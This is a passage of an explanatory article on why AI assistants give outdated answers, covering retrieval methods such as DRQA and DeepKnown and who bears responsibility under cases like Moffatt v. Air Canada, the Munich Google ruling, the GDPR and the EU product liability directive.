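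The rule also has to suit the question. "Pick the highest number" would choose the 14-day limit for the kettle, but the code would have to pick the limit whose dates include 20 May. In a check on 45 questions from a test with real conversation dates, picking the latest statement got 26 right, compared with 29 for the model answering directly. The difference could easily be chance. One of the failures was on a question that asked for the previous value, for which the latest is always wrong, and another was on a question that needed information from an earlier period.

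### Favouring the document that inspires confidence

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, July 2026) describes another method, which needs no stored dates. It changes how a model picks each word when its documents disagree. The method resembles context-aware decoding, but it compares the documents with each other rather than with the model's memory.

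Before answering, the model reads each document separately and judges whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes" is the document's confidence, $q_i$. Then, for every new word, the method calculates how sharply the model's predictions favour a few words when it reads only document $i$. This gives a second confidence, $c_{i,t}$. Both run from 0 to 1, and their sum is the document's score, $s_{i,t}$. The method finds the documents with the highest and lowest scores, $i^+$ and $i^-$, and adjusts the model's logits $\mathbf{z}$:

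$$\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{z}_t^{\text{all}} + (s_{i^+,t} - s_{i^-,t})\,\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{i^+} - \mathbf{z}_t^{i^-}\big)$$

The model still reads all the documents together, but words favoured by the best-scoring document become more likely. The further apart the two scores are, the stronger the effect.

The DRQA benchmark has 568 questions about invented company facts that no model could know from training. In the smaller version, each question comes with five documents: one correct, one containing misinformation, one outdated and two that don't answer the question. The larger version has ten documents per question, two of them outdated. Each outdated document is dated six months to three years before the correct one and has no label such as "archived".

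| Model | Five documents, ordinary | Five documents, new method | Ten documents, ordinary | Ten documents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The method helped every model, but at least 78% of answers were still wrong. The paper doesn't give a separate score for outdated documents, so the gains could come mostly from avoiding misinformation or irrelevant text.

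The method probably won't detect outdated information, because its formula doesn't compare dates. The shop's two returns pages could both get high scores, since each contains enough information to answer a question about returns and gives one clear number. An irrelevant document, such as a kettle announcement, would probably score lowest. The method would then favour one of the two returns pages, possibly the wrong one.

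The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of dates very well either. Li and colleagues describe a document's date as the only sign that it is outdated, but their instructions for writing these documents also required the old answer to refer to a different period. For a question about food waste in the second quarter of 2024, a reader could rule out a document with figures for early 2023 from its text, without checking its date. The scores may also understate what the models detected, because only the first sentence of each answer counted. In one example, the answer from ordinary decoding was marked wrong because it began with a warning about a discrepancy between the documents, though a customer might have found that warning useful.

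The method is also slow, because the model has to process every document separately as it writes. With Qwen 3.5 2B, the DRQA test using five documents took 20 minutes instead of 5, and the test using ten took 38 minutes instead of 8.

### A system that filters by date

Date fields are already in commercial use. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, a Chinese system that answers questions about official rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidy. When the system adds a document, a model extracts the issuing body, the dates, the region, the people covered and links to earlier versions, and people review the results. The system removes documents that don't apply before ranking the rest. If the remaining evidence is insufficient, it declines to answer and reports what is missing.

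DeepKnown and Google's Gemini File Search were tested on the same 200 questions, using the same set of about 73,000 documents. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service scored 88.1. The two products use different models, indexes and answer formats, so the 9.6-point gap doesn't measure the value of the date fields.

Google's service returned nothing or gave no citation for eight questions, which automatically scored zero and account for up to 4 points of the gap. Seven other answers scored zero because they were wrong. The paper describes three of these, including one that gave a county's housing targets instead of the city's, and doesn't attribute any of them to an outdated version. The test also comes from DeepKnown's developers, though they have published the questions, answers and scores.

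### What the records cost

A page rarely states when its rule will end, because its author doesn't know. The shop's old page had no end date until the new page appeared, so the system has to find the replacement and connect the two. Finding it can be difficult if the pages use different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The report of the flaw matches the question well, but the note announcing the fix ranked 420th among 2,300 documents. A stored link from the report to the fix would solve this, but a person or program has to create it first.

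An empty end date can also mean either that the rule still applies or that nobody has checked. A system should store these two cases separately, because only the first justifies a confident answer. The distinction matters for the model too, because large models nearly always rejected expired documents when the prompt stated an end date.

Wrong dates can do more harm than missing ones. An age penalty moves a valid old document down the list, but a strict filter removes it if its recorded end date is wrong. DeepKnown therefore filters only on details extracted with high confidence and uses the rest only to adjust the ranking. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time. These safeguards also let some outdated documents through.

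A new document may replace only part of an old one. If the shop's new page changes the time limit but doesn't mention who pays for return postage, the old postage rule may still apply. A link that marks the whole old page as replaced would hide that rule. A current document can also contain a rule that no longer applies. The current text of the Korean decree, for example, still includes the addendum that ceased to have effect in 2018. The system therefore needs dates for each rule, not just each document. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a review of legal retrieval, warns that storing every version of a law in full creates many copies of the unchanged provisions, which can crowd other results out of the top of the list.

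Some dates require a legal judgement, and a single end date in a database would hide the uncertainty in that judgement. Experts could read the Korean addendum as giving firms a further grace period after March 2018, or as giving them none. Of 189 cases where the readings gave different results, company disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130.

The links also need maintenance. *MoM* explains why keeping old records and marking them as replaced works less well for AI agents than for ordinary databases. A database has fixed fields, but an agent has to infer from a conversation which record a statement concerns, and the model that writes the update can make mistakes. Chao and colleagues found that a change can also invalidate notes that don't mention it.

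Checking the source before every answer would catch many updates, but each check adds a delay and fails if the site is down. An engineering post on tianpan.co (2026) suggests storing a version number with each memory and comparing it with the source's current version, or having the source send a notice when something changes. These methods suit a company's own customer database better than other people's websites, which mostly send no such notices. A live check also can't replace an archive. If the assistant fetched the shop's returns page in August, it would find the 14-day rule, but the 30-day rule that applied to the kettle might no longer be online.

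## Who is responsible for outdated answers

Storing dates, links and old versions costs money, and the party that could do this work is often not the one an outdated answer harms. Five parties have some control over whether an answer is current:

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Whether a page is correct, has dates and links to its replacement |
| Index operator | How often the system refreshes its copies, and whether it deletes old ones |
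| Model developer | What the model learns, how it handles expired documents, and which cutoff the developer discloses |
| Deployer, the company that offers the assistant | Which documents the assistant searches, what its prompt contains, and what warnings and tests there are |
| User | Whether to open the source, and which details to give, such as a date of purchase |

One company can have several of these roles. The shop publishes its returns policy, deploys the assistant and may also run the index.

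### The cheapest way to prevent each error

Legal scholars use the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost, and some argue that the law should usually make this party pay. For outdated answers, which party this is depends on where the error began.

Suppose the shop published its new policy but left the old page unchanged. The employee writing the new page could add "for purchases before 1 July 2026" to the old one in about a minute. This would help every search engine and assistant that reads the page, and large models nearly always reject an expired document when the prompt states its end date. The publisher can prevent this error with the least effort, because anyone else would have to discover the change and connect the two pages.

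A broadcaster cannot revise decades of archived news stories whenever the facts change. It can easily provide a reliable date for each story, but the deployer then has to make sure that the date reaches the model and the reader.

Now suppose the shop corrected its page, but the assistant still answers from a copy made on 15 June. Only the index operator can replace that copy. Crawling the open web more often takes a lot of resources and brings smaller and smaller gains. A shop that indexes its own site can use far fewer resources by having its publishing software refresh the index and clear saved answers whenever an employee edits a page.

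In another case, the system retrieves the current page, but the model still answers "30 days". The publisher and the index operator have done everything right. The shop, as the deployer, is in the best position to catch this error because it knows its rules have changed, and an employee could ask the assistant about returns on 1 July and check the answer. The developer doesn't know which shops changed their rules that morning, but it is in the best position to make such errors rarer because it could do so for all its customers at once.

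Leaving users to check answers is usually the most time-consuming option. If customers ask the assistant 10,000 questions a month and take two minutes to check each answer, they spend about 333 hours a month. If 1% of the answers are outdated, that is 200 minutes for each error they find. Checking every answer is worthwhile only when a mistake would have serious consequences, for instance before taking a medicine.

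### The case for and against each duty

A publisher is often the first to know that a rule has changed, but many publishers never asked AI companies to use their pages, and some of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally block those companies. A duty to keep every old page current would give publishers unpaid work, and some might delete their archives to avoid it. A customer who bought a kettle in May would then have no way to find the rule that applied to the purchase. Such a duty makes more sense for a company's own terms or a government's own guidance, because people rely on those pages directly.

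Only the index operator can remove an old copy from the index, so it can reasonably have a duty to refresh pages and act on reports of outdated ones. But it can't tell whether a faithful copy of a neglected page is true, and a general duty to delete old documents would force it to remove laws and guarantees that still apply.

Developers decide how to train their models and can test them on changed facts before release. However, nobody can expect a model to know about events after its cutoff without searching, and developers cannot see the documents that each deployer adds. Developers could still meet a narrower duty to disclose cutoffs accurately, including the subjects where knowledge ends earlier, and to test whether the model applies an end date given in its prompt.

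The case for a duty on deployers is stronger because they choose to offer the assistant, benefit from it and can read its logs. The main objection is that a small shop can't inspect the model it rents, and fear of liability could make it remove a useful service. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that liability could make many uses of AI agents commercially unviable. Techdirt adds that Google could remove AI summaries from its German search results, whereas a chatbot company that removed its AI answers would have nothing left to sell.

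This argument is a serious objection to making companies pay for every error, but a weak reason for a shop not to test its assistant after changing its own policy. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the danger. When Google argued in a Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, the judges noted that it had offered no evidence for this.

Users alone know some facts, such as when they bought a kettle or whether they have moved house. They also know best how much depends on the answer. But they have no reason to check an answer that looks current. It is fairer to expect them to check after a specific warning that gives the date of the source page.

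### Moffatt and the chatbot cases

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund.

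The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

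The Air Canada case did not address whether the chatbot's information was outdated. An Air Canada representative wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. This might suggest that the chatbot had given an old rule, but the tribunal didn't find that the rule had ever been correct. Air Canada gave no details of how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

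The same reasoning could apply to an expired answer, but what counts as reasonable care would matter more. If the shop's assistant gave the old limit for ten minutes after midnight on 1 July while the index updated, the shop could argue that it had taken reasonable care. After two weeks, that argument would be weak, especially since the shop chose the date of the change.

A German appeal court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists, using titles they didn't hold, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), which compares this decision with *Moffatt*, there are early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The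 ruling was not final in June (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026), and the clinic could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### Whose statement is a search summary?

In those two cases, the company was answering questions about itself. A search engine instead summarises other people's pages. According to *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, search engines are normally liable for such content only once they know that it breaks the law and fail to act.

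On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), declined to apply this protection to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two publishing companies had complained that the overviews associated them with subscription scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they evaluated the results in new words and a new order and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It banned most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said in June that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported.

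The ruling concerned invented connections, and parts of its reasoning fit outdated answers less well. The court pointed out that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages behind it. This comparison tests faithfulness, so it would catch the false link to a scam but not "30 days", because the old returns page supports that answer. A complaints procedure for outdated answers would also have to accept evidence from outside the cited pages, such as the new policy.

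The court was also concerned that the publishers had nobody else to sue, because no website had made the false claims. With an outdated answer, a website usually did make the statement, even if it was right at the time. But having a source is not a complete defence, because the court also held Google responsible for some claims that might have come from customer reviews, on the grounds that Google's AI had rephrased them.

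A Berlin court took a different view four days later. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Grünecker, reports that the court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, partly because users understand the summaries as information from other websites. The two rulings don't directly conflict, since they applied different areas of law. But if courts applied the Berlin court's reasoning to Copilot's answer about NATO, they would attribute the claim to CBC, whose story was correct in 2023, and perhaps nobody would be liable.

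American courts are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have a suit over false AI statements dismissed. The case can continue, but that ruling doesn't decide who is liable. None of these cases in Canada, Germany or the United States depended on a statement that had once been true.

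### Personal data must be kept up to date

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses outdated personal data. The German privacy site datenschutz notizen summarises Article 5(1)(d) as requiring that personal data be accurate and, "where necessary, kept up to date", and that organisations erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under the regulation, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An archive can keep a 2023 article naming a company's chief executive at the time, but an assistant that names the same person as today's chief executive is using the information for a different purpose.

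The rule covers only information about people, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it because they were companies, and it doesn't cover the shop's returns limit or the number of NATO members. It applies much more clearly to an AI agent's notes about its user. If the company behind the agent still stores "lives in Leeds" as the user's current address after the move to Bristol, it has inaccurate personal data. The words "where necessary" make it debatable how quickly the company has to notice a change that the user mentions only in passing.

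The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under this rule in April 2024 because ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to certain prompts only by blocking everything about Schrems.

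The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* describes a later noyb complaint, which was made to a regulator although the headline calls it a lawsuit. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. CPO Magazine describes an earlier complaint in Poland about errors in a biography of the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik.

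The first two complaints rely on the duty to be accurate, not the duty to keep data up to date, because a birthday never changes and the murders never happened. OpenAI's reply still matters for outdated facts, which are just as hard to edit out of a trained model. A person who has left a job could have the same difficulty as Schrems if the model keeps giving the old employer it learned in training.

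### What the new product liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial change to an older AI system, through an update or its own continued learning, can bring it under the new rules.

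The directive counts software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. But its introductory text states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. The directive therefore covers a program that miscalculates a drug dose but not an e-book that gives an outdated one. If an AI assistant repeats the e-book's dose, courts will have to decide whether its answer is information or a fault in how the software works.

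One of the directive's examples suggests that old data can sometimes make a product defective. In that example, the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system counts as a component of the system if the manufacturer controls the supply. A lawyer could argue that the index behind a medical assistant has the same function, although the assistant might still work in some form without the index.

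Even if courts accept that argument, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

| Result of an outdated answer | Kind of harm covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured by a dose that doctors no longer recommend | Yes |
| An obsolete command from a coding assistant destroys family photos | Yes, but there may be no financial loss if a free backup exists |
| The same command destroys a company's files | No |
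| A customer misses a return deadline and loses the price of a kettle | No |

In the first two cases, the claimant would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. The last case involves pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to other laws. Moffatt's claim would have failed under the directive for the same reason.

The rules on missing updates also seem relevant to ageing models. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the updates were within its control. A developer that hosts its own model can update it at any time, so it would struggle to claim that an update was outside its control.

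It is less clear whether new medical knowledge counts as such an update. The article's wording is broad enough to include it, but the introductory text explains the provision in terms of security flaws. The directive also creates no duty to supply updates, and under it a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. A model with a 2025 cutoff is therefore not defective just because its successor has a 2026 cutoff. A claimant would have to show that the outdated knowledge made the model less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

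The directive would help users, who can't see why an answer is outdated. If both the company selling an assistant and the maker of a faulty component are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A company that puts its own name on someone else's software can also count as the manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective assistant owes the same amount even if a neglected web page contributed to the harm.

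### Disclosures and disclaimers

The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure than on compensation. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for this summary includes the latest date on which the developer collected data. Developers must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, with some exceptions for open models.

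The date of the last data collection is useful, but it can make a model look more current than it is, because the model's knowledge of some subjects ends much earlier. Disclosure also doesn't compensate anyone. The Munich court held that the publishers couldn't base their claim on the Act, which let them only complain to a regulator, in addition to any rights they had under other laws.

Companies often want to sound reliable without taking responsibility for their AI's answers. In the Munich hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI answers and can check the links. After losing, it told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate and that "they are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", in a statement that Security Management reproduces. The two positions are compatible, since a mostly accurate service can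 still need checking. But the court observed that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to check every link, and that the overviews contained no sign that they might be unreliable.

With this wording, Google promises less about outdated facts than it seems to. An answer based on the shop's old page does "reflect the information that exists on the web", because the page is still online.

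Under the product liability directive, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, and a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. Ignoring a warning that a drug guideline was from 2019 would be stronger evidence of fault than ignoring a notice, shown under every answer, that AI can make mistakes.

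### Who pays, who is to blame and who can fix it

A company can be legally liable for an outdated answer without having done anything morally wrong. Liability under the directive doesn't require fault, and neither did the order against Google, which required the company to stop making the statements but awarded no damages. Moral blame depends more on what a party knew. A shop that tests its assistant, finds that it still gives the old limit and leaves it running is more to blame than one whose index fails overnight, even if customers lose the same amount in both cases.

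A company can also deserve blame without being legally liable. Suppose a customer asks a general chatbot, not the shop's own assistant, how long they have to return a kettle, and returns it too late because the answer was "30 days". The shop didn't give the answer, and the directive doesn't cover the loss. The ruling against Google protected companies that the AI had described falsely, not readers who relied on its answers. The customer may have a claim under other national laws but could easily end up paying for the kettle. If the chatbot's maker knew that it often gave expired rules and advertised it as up to date, the maker would still deserve some of the blame.

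The party best placed to fix the problem may be neither liable nor to blame. A newspaper does nothing wrong by leaving an old story online, but a clear date on the page could prevent many errors. Similarly, the shop may have to compensate a customer when the fault is in a supplier's index. Contracts can make the party that can fix the problem pay for it, for example by requiring the supplier to refresh its copies within a day and to cover the shop's losses if it doesn't. To enforce such a contract, the shop needs a record of which pages the index contained and which text the model received. Otherwise it can't tell whether the supplier's copy was old or the model failed to use a current one.
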